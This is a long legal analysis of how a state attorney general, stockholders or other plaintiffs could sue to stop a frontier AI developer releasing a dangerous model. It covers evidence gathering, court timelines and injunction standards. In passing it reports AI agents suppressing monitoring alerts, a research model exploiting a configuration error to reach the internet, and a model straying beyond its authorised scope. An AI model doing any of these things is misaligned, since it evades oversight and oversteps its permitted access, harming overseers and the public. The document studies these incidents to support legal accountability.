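Developers will probably argue first that only the federal government can regulate AI. Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict, but Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Suits under nuisance and consumer protection law are also harder to challenge, because those laws apply to every business. The developers' position could improve quickly if Congress passes a bill now under debate that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Developers would then argue that a model that has passed its audit can't be a nuisance, and the outcome would depend largely on whether Congress chose to preserve state claims.

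A better objection is that judges are the wrong people to decide. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked federal judges to cap power companies' greenhouse gas emissions as a nuisance. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which has scientists and can write rules for everyone. California judges can likewise refuse a UCL injunction that would require them to settle complex economic policy. This objection is strong against the nonprofits' freeze but weaker against California's claims about a company that failed to watch its own agents, which resemble an ordinary case about a careless factory. There is also no AI agency for a judge to defer to, so declining to act would leave the matter to the developers.

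A company could also object that these laws are too vague. It is entitled to know what the law forbids, and an engineer can't tell from "unfair" or "nuisance" how many monitors to assign to a test. But the California Supreme Court has not required much precision. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), it upheld parts of a nuisance injunction against gang members, who had complained that the wording was too vague, because the context made it clear enough. Bonta can also measure OpenAI against its own Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI could hardly call unclear. The eight states have no comparable standard for deciding what counts as "aligned with human values".

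OpenAI's objection that the state has singled it out is weak as a legal defence, since a prosecutor can sue one violator without suing them all. It is also only partly true. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well. The objection is stronger as a policy argument, because if a judge halts one developer's training, its rivals carry on and the public may be no safer. It counts for much less against an order to test securely, because a sandbox that contains the model makes the public safer whatever competitors do.

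These suits may also discourage developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80 incidents, and Florida based its motion on candid statements by OpenAI's leaders. In September the company adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when their significance was uncertain, and within weeks such disclosures were being used as evidence against it. A sensible lawyer at another developer would now advise saying less. Bonta argues that OpenAI has already said too little. He alleges that it responded to his subpoena of 30 September with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

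## Getting evidence and a hearing in time

Bonta sued OpenAI about seven weeks after his office served its subpoena, which is quick for a state investigation, but OpenAI can move faster. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, and it began rolling the model out 27 days later, on 3 September. Anyone who wanted a judge to examine the release beforehand had those 27 days to find evidence, file a suit and get a hearing.

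### Evidence that needs no court order

The developer's safety framework is the easiest document to get, because the company publishes it long before any particular release. It gives the plaintiff a standard the company chose for itself. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is critical if it can find and exploit severe, unknown software flaws on its own or carry out complex attacks on highly secure targets without human help, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

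A system card, the developer's report on a model's test results, is much more specific, but it usually comes out on release day. SB 53 doesn't require earlier disclosure, since it lets the largest developers publish their summary of catastrophic risks at the same time as the model. OpenAI's August announcement was therefore unusually early, and a plaintiff can't count on the next developer to give advance notice.

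Developers also publish research that can be used against them. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts, and Bonta cited this in his complaint, the Associated Press reports.

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which could reveal a danger before any release. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so stockholders can't get them that way, but the office may share them with other state agencies, possibly including an attorney general.

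OpenAI's victims may be a better source of evidence. By 30 September the company had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about incidents of misbehaviour by its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). A recipient that hasn't promised confidentiality can give its notice to an attorney general or a plaintiff's lawyer. The notice is strong evidence for a nuisance claim because the defendant wrote it.

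### Whistleblowers

An employee who has seen the test results could shorten all of this to a day. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents and report what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger. The report must go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The law doesn't mention stockholders, journalists or outside evaluators.

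That omission may matter. Duball cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the company's contact with two such groups, METR and Redwood Research, for their reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Other laws may protect the three employees, but an employee who wants the clearest protection will go to the attorney general. So whistleblowers are likely to help the state more than they help stockholders.

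Stockholders may benefit indirectly from SB 53, which requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors who have received such a report can't easily claim ignorance in an oversight suit. But if a company shares reports only quarterly, a warning that an engineer files in August might reach the board after the release.

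### What a stockholder can demand to see

Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a stockholder inspect the company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The Blue Bell complaint relied on such records. The stockholder must make the demand in writing and under oath, prove ownership and describe the records sought. According to Mondaq, the Court of Chancery has said these formalities are "not onerous, but they are strictly enforced". A stockholder investigating wrongdoing also needs a credible basis for suspecting it, though not proof.

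Until 2025, Delaware judges would let stockholders read emails if the formal board papers weren't enough for their purpose (Mondaq, 2025). On 25 March that year, the legislature narrowed this right to a closed list of records, which includes board and committee minutes, materials that directors received in connection with their actions, and directors' independence questionnaires. The list omits informal email (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025).

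A stockholder who wants more records must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. The exception is still new, and Cooley (2025), a law firm, wondered whether it would apply so often that the rule would have little effect.

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive never forwarded the alarming tests to the directors. The company then has no record of the tests on the new list to hand over, and the stockholder gets minutes that don't mention the danger. The Blue Bell plaintiff needed minutes with that kind of omission, so the narrowed right still works reasonably well against a board that heard nothing. It works badly against the chief executive, whose knowledge will mostly be in emails and chat messages.

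The company has five business days to answer. If it refuses, the stockholder can sue for the records. Although Delaware treats this suit as a summary proceeding, a contested one takes months. AmerisourceBergen's stockholders asked for records about opioids in May 2019, won an order in January 2020 and defended it on appeal until December 2020. Even a cooperative company will usually want to agree on confidentiality terms first, and it may not yet have written the minutes of a recent board meeting.

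Few people can demand to inspect a private developer's records. OpenAI's stockholders are mostly investors and employees, and start-ups often get employees to waive their inspection rights. Directors have a separate right to see records for purposes related to their job, so Christiano or Kolter could probably inspect the Foundation's papers faster than any stockholder could see the PBC's.

Delaware judges expect stockholders to use section 220 to get company records before they bring a derivative suit, because a complaint without specific facts rarely survives the rule on asking the board to sue first. Waiting for the records means missing the release, so a stockholder who wants to stop it has to sue without them and will probably lose.

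### What an attorney general can demand

California's attorney general can subpoena a company before suing it. He doesn't need probable cause, but the inquiry must be within his authority and the requests must be relevant and reasonably definite. If the company doesn't comply, he can ask a judge to compel it. Attorney General Bonta's September subpoena to OpenAI covered more than the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Department of Justice.

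By his account it got him very little, and he sued without waiting for the rest. He can now also demand documents under the ordinary rules, starting ten days after he serves the complaint, and a defendant then normally has 30 days to respond. Those periods total 40 days, 13 more than OpenAI took to release Astra. A judge can shorten them, but an attorney general who starts from nothing will probably finish his investigation too late for the current model, though in time for the next one.

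### Asking the Court of Chancery to hurry

Allen, the judge who wrote *Caremark*, also wrote the usual test for speeding up a case in Chancery. In *Giammargo v. Snapple Beverage Corp.* (1994), he asked whether the plaintiff had a "sufficiently colorable claim" and had shown "a sufficient possibility of a threatened irreparable injury" to justify the cost of a rushed proceeding. A colorable claim is one that isn't frivolous on its face. The plaintiff doesn't have to show that it will probably win or that harm is likely, because the judge is only deciding how fast the case should move.

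The plaintiff files the complaint, the motion for a preliminary injunction and the motion to expedite together. The company responds to the motion to expedite within days, and the judge usually rules on it after a short hearing, often by telephone. If the judge grants it, the parties exchange the most important documents, question a few witnesses under oath, file briefs and argue the injunction. Judges routinely expedite cases this way before stockholders vote on a merger, and the date of the vote sets the schedule.

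An oversight complaint that rests on press reports may fail even the low "colorable" standard, because the company will argue that the stockholder lacks the specific facts needed to excuse a demand on the board. Delay also counts against the plaintiff, and a judge is unlikely to impose a rushed schedule on the company's lawyers if the stockholder's lawyers waited a month to act.

Two disputes between large companies give an idea of how quickly courts move. Twitter sued Musk on 12 July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company. A week later, the Court of Chancery agreed to expedite the case and set the trial for October. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026 and reached an injunction hearing on 14 October. The federal judge had approved early access to files and quick depositions of three former Apple employees the day before, according to Freedom Bunker's *Judge “Highly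 Likely” To Grant Apple Injunction* (2026). So even Apple, a very rich plaintiff with named suspects, took at least ten weeks to reach a hearing.

### The 27 days before GPT-6 Astra

Nobody appears to have sued to stop Astra's release between 7 August and 3 September, so the schedules below are hypothetical. They assume that each plaintiff started work the weekend after the announcement and that no court calendar was full.

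| Plaintiff | Steps | Hearing before 3 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholder who asks for records first | Demand on 10 August; answer due 17 August; suit for the records on 18 August | No. Sixteen days remain for a dispute that usually takes months |
| Stockholder who sues at once in Chancery | Complaint and motion to expedite on 12 August; ruling on speed by 19 August; documents and depositions by 28 August; briefs by 1 September | Barely, on 2 September, if the judge allows a two-week schedule |
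| California's attorney general, by ordinary motion | Complaint and motion served by hand on 10 August; 16 court days' notice | Yes, on 1 September |
| California's attorney general, by emergency order | Temporary restraining order on 11 August; hearing on a preliminary injunction within 15 days, or 22 for good cause | Yes, by 26 August or 2 September, but only if he wins the emergency order |
| Private group that wants to sue as a relator | Application to the attorney general on 10 August | No, unless he approves within days |
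| Anyone who waits for a release date | Emergency request on 2 September | A few hours at most |

The attorney general is in the best position because he can file at once. A dissenting director of the Foundation might follow the same schedule if section 5142 applies to a Delaware charity.

OpenAI could have disrupted the attorney general's schedule by moving the case to federal court. The state judge must then pause the case until a federal judge sends it back, even if the company had no good ground for moving it. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June, was back in state court by mid-September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A state can ask the federal judge for emergency relief in the meantime, but a delay half as long would have used up all 27 days.

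### Too early on 10 August, too late on 2 September

The worst problem, missing from the table, is that OpenAI hadn't decided to release anything in mid-August. It had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. A White House official said the company had "informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release*.

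Judges don't decide unripe disputes, meaning those that depend on events that may never happen. In *XL Specialty Insurance v. WMI Liquidating Trust* (2014), Delaware's Supreme Court considered whether a lawsuit seemed unavoidable sooner or later and whether the material facts had stopped changing. In August the facts about Astra were changing daily, as OpenAI was still testing it and building the safeguards. OpenAI's lawyers would have asked the judge to wait and see what the company released, if anything.

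The plaintiff could have answered that only the release date was in doubt. On the day of the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available because it didn't want to keep powerful models for "a chosen few". The UCL also covers proposed practices, which would have helped the plaintiff. These arguments are reasonable, but a judge who accepted them would still not have known which safeguards to assess.

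The dispute was ripe by 1 September, when Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that a broad release was coming soon, though only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. The rollout began two days later. A plaintiff who first went to court on 2 September would have had to explain why they needed an order overnight after knowing of the danger for 26 days.

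A plaintiff's most practical option is probably to act early and seek advance notice of a release rather than a ban on it. The plaintiff can write to the company requesting, say, 14 days' notice and, if it refuses, sue for an order requiring that notice. The judge needn't decide whether the model is dangerous, and giving notice does the company little harm. Two weeks is about the shortest time in which anyone could prepare a proper hearing. No plaintiff seems to have tried this with an AI developer.

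A claim can also fail because the plaintiff waited too long. A statute of limitations sets a fixed deadline, such as four years for UCL claims, while laches lets a judge reject a claim if the plaintiff's unreasonable delay has hurt the defendant. Chancery judges generally use three years as a guide for breaches of directors' duties, but a plaintiff seeking an emergency order can lose by waiting weeks. Musk's claims against OpenAI failed in May 2026 because they were brought too late, as a later section describes.

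A limitations period is unlikely to bar a claim against next month's release, because the release is a new act. The claim could be barred if the plaintiff is really objecting to something older, such as a change in corporate structure, and mentions the release only to make the case seem urgent. In California, no lapse of time can legalise a public nuisance.

An attorney general who delays can still lose the preliminary injunction, even if the delay doesn't bar the claim. In *Oakland Tribune v. Chronicle Publishing* (1985), a federal appeals court reasoned that a long delay before asking for an injunction implies a lack of urgency. Florida waited almost four months between its complaint and its motion, though the detour through federal court explains much of that. Bonta would have no such excuse if he asked next spring for an injunction over an attack that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026.

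### When the company stops by itself

A case becomes moot when there is nothing left for the judge to decide. A developer that cancels a release the day after a stockholder sues will argue that the suit is moot. Federal judges are wary of this argument because, as the Supreme Court observed in *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953), a defendant who could end a case simply by stopping would be "free to return to his old ways". The defendant therefore has the heavy burden of showing that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to resume. State courts have similar rules.

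OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Nobody outside the company had any say in when training would resume. In response to Florida's motion, OpenAI's spokesman said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place", WLRN reports.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but the public found out only on 23 October. If the Florida judge had shelved the motion because of the pause, OpenAI could have trained for three weeks before anyone could ask him to revive it. A promise to pause should not make a case moot if the company can resume without telling anyone.

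A plaintiff who wins that argument can still be refused the injunction, because *W. T. Grant* also requires some real danger that the violation will recur. The government lost on that point, and OpenAI has a decent case on it too. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that during the pause the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and blocked internet access. OpenAI can say that the training it resumed was different from the training it stopped. The plaintiff would reply that METR and Redwood, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review, said they hadn't verified the company's fixes for those weaknesses. A judge might then want an outside check before accepting that the danger had passed.

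It is less clear whether a lawsuit can continue when the company shelves the product. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Someone who had sued to block that release would then have had no release date or decision to challenge. If the company said only that it had postponed the release, the case might survive, but the judge would have little reason to hurry. If it had abandoned the model, the judge would probably dismiss the case and leave the plaintiff free to sue again over the next model.

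Instead of relying on a press statement, the plaintiff can ask for a promise that the court can enforce. After the judge in Apple's case signalled that he would probably grant an injunction, OpenAI agreed not to use the trade secrets that Apple says it took, and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce that agreement and punish a breach, according to *OpenAI pranon të mos përdorë sekretet tregtare të pretenduara të Apple*, an article on the Albanian news site 24-ore that relays a Bloomberg report. A developer that means to pause a training run gives up little by making a similar promise, at least if it can ask the judge to lift it once the safeguards are ready. If the developer refuses, the judge may doubt that it will keep to the pause.

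A training run can also finish, and the company will then say that there is nothing left to stop. Under an exception, federal courts can still hear a dispute that is likely to recur between the same parties but always ends before a court can resolve it. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court considered even two years too short for full review. A run that takes months is easily short enough, but the exception applies only if the developer is likely to train its next model in the same way. The case can then continue over that next model, but the exception provides no remedy for the finished one. A release through the developer's own servers doesn't need the exception, because a judge can still order the developer to end it.

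Stockholders' lawyers have another reason to sue even if they expect the company to back down. When a Delaware company makes a suit moot by fixing the problem, the court can order it to pay the plaintiff's legal fees if the claim had merit when filed and the fix benefited the company or its stockholders. The court presumes that the suit caused the fix unless the company proves otherwise.

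## Meeting the injunction standard when the harm has not happened

A plaintiff who gets a hearing before the release must still persuade the judge to act on a danger that may never materialise. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a million deaths, the expected number of deaths from releasing it is 10,000. That is an appalling risk by everyday standards, but under injunction law the harm counts as unlikely, and federal judges refuse preliminary injunctions against unlikely harms.

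### The tests side by side

The test depends on whether the case is in the Court of Chancery, a federal court or a California state court. All federal judges start from the four requirements the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Federal judges in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, may also use a "sliding scale".

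| Court | Chance of winning the case | Chance of irreparable harm | Where a small chance of a very large harm runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware Court of Chancery | Reasonable probability | Imminent and genuine, not speculative | The judge may call the harm speculative, and in a derivative suit it must be the company's |
| Federal courts under *Winter* | Likely | Likely | A 1% chance isn't likely, however large the harm |
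| Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit | Serious questions are enough if the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff | Likely | The same: the scale relaxes only the chance of winning |
| California state courts | At least some possibility | Weighed together with the chance of winning | Least trouble, though the judge still has to believe in the danger |

Delaware judges have some room to let a strong showing on one requirement make up for a marginal showing on another, as the Court of Chancery accepted in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Cantor* (1998). California's highest court went further in *Butt v. State of California* (1992). Under its rule, the more harm a plaintiff can show, the less certain it has to be of winning, and the reverse. A plaintiff who fears a catastrophe would therefore prefer a California state court to a federal court in California.

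### Why the harm must be likely

In *Winter*, an environmental group wanted to limit the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because the noise can injure whales. The lower courts required a plaintiff with a strong case to show only a possibility of irreparable harm. The U.S. Supreme Court found this too lenient in 2008. It reasoned, in a passage Brown and Fazio quote in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, that an injunction is an extraordinary remedy and the plaintiff must clearly show that it deserves one.

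The rule that a plaintiff must show more than a possibility of harm protects defendants before anyone has proved anything against them. Almost any harm is possible, so without the rule, a plaintiff with a good legal argument and a frightening scenario could restrain a business for years. AI developers would be unusually exposed, because frightening scenarios about AI are easy to find.

The requirement that harm be likely does not account for the size of the harm. If a one-in-a-hundred chance counts as "not likely", the judge never gets to weigh whether the harm would be the loss of a warehouse or an epidemic. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, pointed out that courts had sometimes accepted a lower likelihood of harm when the plaintiff was very likely to win, and she did not believe the majority had ruled that out.

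Lower courts have mostly read the decision more strictly. Brown and Fazio note that the majority never directly addressed the sliding scale, and the Ninth Circuit kept it in 2011, but only for plaintiffs who also show likely irreparable harm. The judge in Musk's case applied that version and found that his company xAI had not shown irreparable harm (Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

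### Turning an unlikely harm into a likely one

The plaintiff's best way to meet *Winter* is to show a smaller harm that is likely. A state could point to OpenAI's 80 or more incidents and argue that the next round of tests will probably lead to agents breaking into someone else's computers, and that money can't undo the theft of private data. If the judge accepts this, she can also consider the worst outcomes when she balances the hardships. The order has to fit the harm that justifies it, though, so a likely break-in supports an order to contain the agents but hardly supports a ban on training.

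A plaintiff can also describe the harm as the loss of a right. Delaware judges treat an uninformed stockholder vote as irreparable harm, because nobody can later recreate the vote that informed stockholders would have cast. If OpenAI released a model without consulting the Foundation's safety committee, the committee would certainly lose its say on release day, whatever the model did afterwards. This is an inference, but it looks like the most promising route in any of the claims against OpenAI.

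A bolder argument is that the risk is itself the injury, because people who live with a 1% chance of death are worse off today. Judges accept this only partly. A federal plaintiff can sue over a substantial and imminent risk, but in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court held that people can't create a right to sue by spending money on precautions against a speculative threat.

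### Whose harm counts

A stockholder in a derivative suit sues on behalf of the company, so the relevant harm is the company's. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, the relevant losses are the company's legal bills, lost customers and perhaps a forced closure, rather than the deaths themselves. These losses may be far smaller than the harm to the public, since a company can't lose more than it owns. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article about suits to stop a particle collider, writes that American common law awards nothing for death itself. Statutes let families sue, and an estate can claim for pain suffered before death, but someone who instantly kills a person with no family may owe nothing.

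The company also bears the cost of the injunction, so the judge would compare what it might lose from a release with what it would lose from the delay. Even a reckless release can be worth the risk to the company. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, of which victims could recover $50 billion from the developer. The company's expected loss is $500 million, and it may expect to earn several times that.

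A federal judge can consider harm to people outside the case as part of the public interest, but a Delaware judge usually considers it only when balancing the hardships. Strine's comment in *Massey* that mine safety laws protect miners, not stockholders, suggests that a Delaware judge might not accept the deaths of strangers as irreparable harm to a stockholder. A stockholder in a public benefit corporation has a stronger argument, because the directors must weigh the interests of the people the company affects. No judge has decided whether that duty makes those people's deaths irreparable harm to the stockholder.

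An attorney general avoids this problem because the suit can count the deaths of residents in full as the harm. In California, the attorney general may also benefit from the presumption for public bodies.

The public interest can also favour the developer. The Navy won in *Winter* because its need to train against submarines plainly outweighed the plaintiffs' interests, and the Court relied heavily on sworn statements from senior officers. A developer that sells to the military could ask officers for similar statements. It would also argue that patients are waiting for drugs the model might help discover.

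### A formula for the cost of being wrong

Richard Posner, a judge who liked economics, expressed the balancing in algebra in the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986). A maker of surgical staplers had dropped its American distributor the day after their contract renewed, and the distributor had won a preliminary injunction, which the appeals court upheld. Posner reasoned that a judge with an incomplete record will sometimes be wrong, so she should choose the order whose likely mistakes cost less. She should grant the injunction only if

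P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm the plaintiff suffers if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm the defendant suffers if the judge wrongly grants it. Harm to third parties counts toward Hp if a wrongful refusal would cause it, and toward Hd if a wrongful grant would.

In an invented example, a state has a 30% chance of winning its case against a release that has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion loss. Posner's Hp is the size of the harm, so discounting it for the chance that the harm never happens is an extra step, but one in keeping with his reasoning. The expected harm is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Multiplying that by the 30% chance of winning gives $1.5 billion on the left side. The right side is 70% of the cost of delay, so the two sides are equal when delay costs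 about $2.14 billion ($1.5 billion ÷ 0.7). If delay would cost less than that, the judge should grant the injunction. If the developer would permanently lose $500 million for each month of waiting, the judge could justify a delay of about four months.

The break-even cost moves a great deal with the two probabilities:

| Chance of the $500 billion loss | 10% chance of winning | 30% chance of winning | 50% chance of winning |
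|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $56 million | $214 million | $500 million |
| 1% | $556 million | $2.14 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% | $2.8 billion | $10.7 billion | $25 billion |

The 1% should include only the risk that the order removes. If a rival is about to release a similar model, stopping this one might cut the world's risk by only 0.2 percentage points, and the break-even cost falls from $2.14 billion to $429 million. The order may also only postpone the danger until after the trial, unless the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards.

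The type of claim matters too. In a nuisance suit, the state must prove that the model is dangerous, so doubts about the danger lower both its chance of winning and the expected harm, but in a suit over a skipped safety committee, they lower only the expected harm. A plaintiff with a choice of claims should prefer one it can win without proving the danger.

A judge applying *Winter* could accept every number in the example and still refuse the injunction. A harm with a 1% chance isn't likely, and a plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning probably isn't likely to win. A federal plaintiff must meet each requirement separately, so a huge harm can't make up for a small probability as it can under the formula. In the Ninth Circuit, a 30% chance of winning might be enough to raise a serious question, but the 1% chance of harm would still defeat the motion. A California state judge has the most freedom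 to reason as Posner did.

Posner wrote that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard" and merely restated the usual factors. Judge Swygert, who dissented, thought it would only encourage lawyers to dress up their arguments in numbers.

Posner used cost-benefit arithmetic to assess a particle collider on Long Island that some people feared would destroy the Earth. As Johnson recounts, Posner counted $2.1 billion in benefits, $1.7 billion in costs and a one-in-a-million chance, over ten years, of losing the human race, which he valued at $500 trillion after discounting. The result was a net loss of $100 million. Johnson then valued each life at $35,000 instead of $50,000 and raised the benefits to $3 billion, with no less justification, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. If the loss is infinite, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. This kind of calculation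 can help identify which number the parties disagree about, but it can't supply that number.

### When the experts disagree about the 1%

In the AI case the parties would fight hardest over the 1% estimate. The state's expert might say 5% and the developer's might say one in a million, and neither could point to past catastrophes for support. The judge doesn't have to pick a number, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof and loses if the experts seem equally credible.

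A federal judge can appoint her own expert, although finding one with no ties to a developer takes time the plaintiff may not have. She can also exclude unreliable experts under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which tells judges to consider whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether they generally accept it. Johnson thinks none of this helps when scientists' own safety is the issue, because testing the theory means running the experiment, and general acceptance proves little when the scientists who accept the theory all want the experiment to go ahead.

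His criticism applies only partly to AI. Researchers can safely measure whether a model helps amateurs plan a biological weapon or breaks out of an isolated sandbox. But they can't measure the chance that someone will actually misuse it, or what a much more capable model would do outside the laboratory. So the judge could expect evidence on what the model does in tests and mostly opinion on the rest.

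The best precedent for acting when experts disagree is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), which Johnson considers close to a doomsday case. A mining company in eastern Kentucky was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, and a railway feared that the mountainside would slide onto its track. Each side called a similar number of experts. The trial judge refused an injunction because a landslide would kill someone only if it coincided with a passing train. The Sixth Circuit conceded that a disaster was unlikely but reversed him, saying that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

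Taken literally, that sentence would prohibit even railways, which carry some risk of death. The facts were also stronger than they would be in an AI case, because the trial judge had found that some subsidence was probable, and the doubt was mainly about where and when the slide would come. The decision predates *Winter* by more than sixty years. Despite these limits, it gives a state judge respectable authority for treating a small chance of death differently from a small chance of losing money.

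The plaintiff can also attack the developer's figure without offering its own. Johnson borrows an argument from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The true figure is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

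Suppose a developer's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10% chance that their tests are flawed, in which case the true risk is 5%. The total risk is then 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%, fifty times the developer's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the tests are flawed. The philosophers' evidence that mistakes are common includes a study that found faulty statistics at a rate of about 11% in two leading journals. The plaintiff would still have to justify the 5% figure, which the developer's lawyers would question most closely.

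### Bacteria, alfalfa and a particle collider

The leading American cases on feared technologies arose under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), critics of biotechnology sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for approving the first planned outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria, which University of California scientists wanted to spray on potato plants to reduce frost damage. The trial judge stopped the experiment and barred the NIH from approving any others. The D.C. Circuit did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, but it upheld the ban on the experiment because the NIH had barely examined whether they might spread beyond the field. It lifted the wider ban, so the NIH could approve other releases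 if it assessed them properly. The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987.

The Supreme Court was less receptive in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). The Department of Agriculture had stopped regulating alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive weedkiller, without first preparing a full environmental study. Growers of ordinary alfalfa feared that bees would carry pollen from the engineered crop into their fields. A federal judge cancelled the department's decision and banned almost all new planting nationwide until it finished the study. The Supreme Court reversed the ban 7 to 1. It held that judges may not presume that a breach of NEPA deserves an injunction, and shouldn't issue one if a milder remedy would be enough. Cancelling the decision was milder, and it already made planting the crop unlawful. The Court did agree that the risk of contamination gave the growers standing,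 partly because they had to pay to test their crops.

*Sancho v. Department of Energy* is the only one of the three cases that concerned the destruction of the Earth. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal judge in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the Franco-Swiss border, until the United States had studied its dangers. They feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the planet. CERN, the European physics laboratory that built the collider, has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, so Sancho and Wagner sued the American agencies that had helped pay for it. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the American role was too small to bring the collider under NEPA. According to Tan, writing in a University of Michigan law journal, the United States had contributed a small share of the estimated $8 billion cost and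 had only a non-voting observer's seat at CERN. Gillmor acknowledged a real disagreement among scientists but thought the political process should settle it.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2010 for a reason that matters more to AI plaintiffs. It held that Wagner had no standing because a speculative fear of future harm isn't an injury. It added that the lack of an American environmental study would not have caused the destruction of the Earth. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports that the European Court of Human Rights refused to stop the Large Hadron Collider, and that Wagner's earlier suits against the Long Island collider failed on procedural grounds.

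The plaintiffs in these cases who stopped something, at least for a while, showed that an agency had skipped a legally required review. No plaintiff persuaded a court that a technology was too dangerous to use. No federal agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so NEPA gives an AI plaintiff little to work with. State law offers rough equivalents of a required review, such as the safety framework that SB 53 obliges a developer to follow or the committee's approval right at OpenAI. *Heckler* supports a plaintiff who can show that the developer skipped one of those steps, but not one who argues that the developer took every step and reached the wrong answer.

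*Monsanto* may be less of an obstacle to plaintiffs than it looks. The growers in that case lost their injunction because the court could use a milder remedy, cancelling a government permit. A judge in an AI case has no permit to cancel, so she would probably look for another milder remedy, such as ordering the missing test before release.

### Johnson's proposal for judging the scientists

The collider suits ended before any judge considered the physics, and Johnson wrote his article to work out how a judge could have done so. He thought judges faced two bad choices. If they always dismiss such cases because the science is too hard, scientists alone decide whether their own experiments are safe. If they always grant an injunction as a precaution, anyone can stop any experiment that is too complicated for a layperson to understand.

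A plaintiff must first show that a court may forbid conduct merely because it is careless. Judges sometimes forbid conduct because of risk alone, as when they issue orders against violent partners who have made no specific threat, or against employees who seem likely to reveal trade secrets in a new job. In 1976 a New Jersey judge protected a telephone worker from her colleagues' cigarette smoke. Otherwise such injunctions are rare, partly because regulators or the police usually deal with the danger. That reason applies less well to frontier AI, because no regulator decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

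Johnson proposes that the judge set aside the physics and examine the people and methods behind the safety claim, which is the kind of evidence courts handle every day. He suggests four lines of inquiry. The last column, which applies them to AI developers, is an inference.

| What the judge examines | What Johnson found at CERN | Possible equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the underlying theory is settled | Scientists had dropped two earlier safety arguments after new theoretical work cast doubt on them | Methods of testing for dangerous capabilities are only a few years old |
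| Whether the work may contain errors | The final argument depended on observations of eight stars, five of them from a single paper | Tests that give a model too little time or too few tools |
| Whether group habits led people to dismiss warnings | Insiders mocked critics, and one joked about using his laser pointer on colleagues who disagreed | OpenAI staff reportedly linked suspicious activity to tests but advised that they needn't stop |
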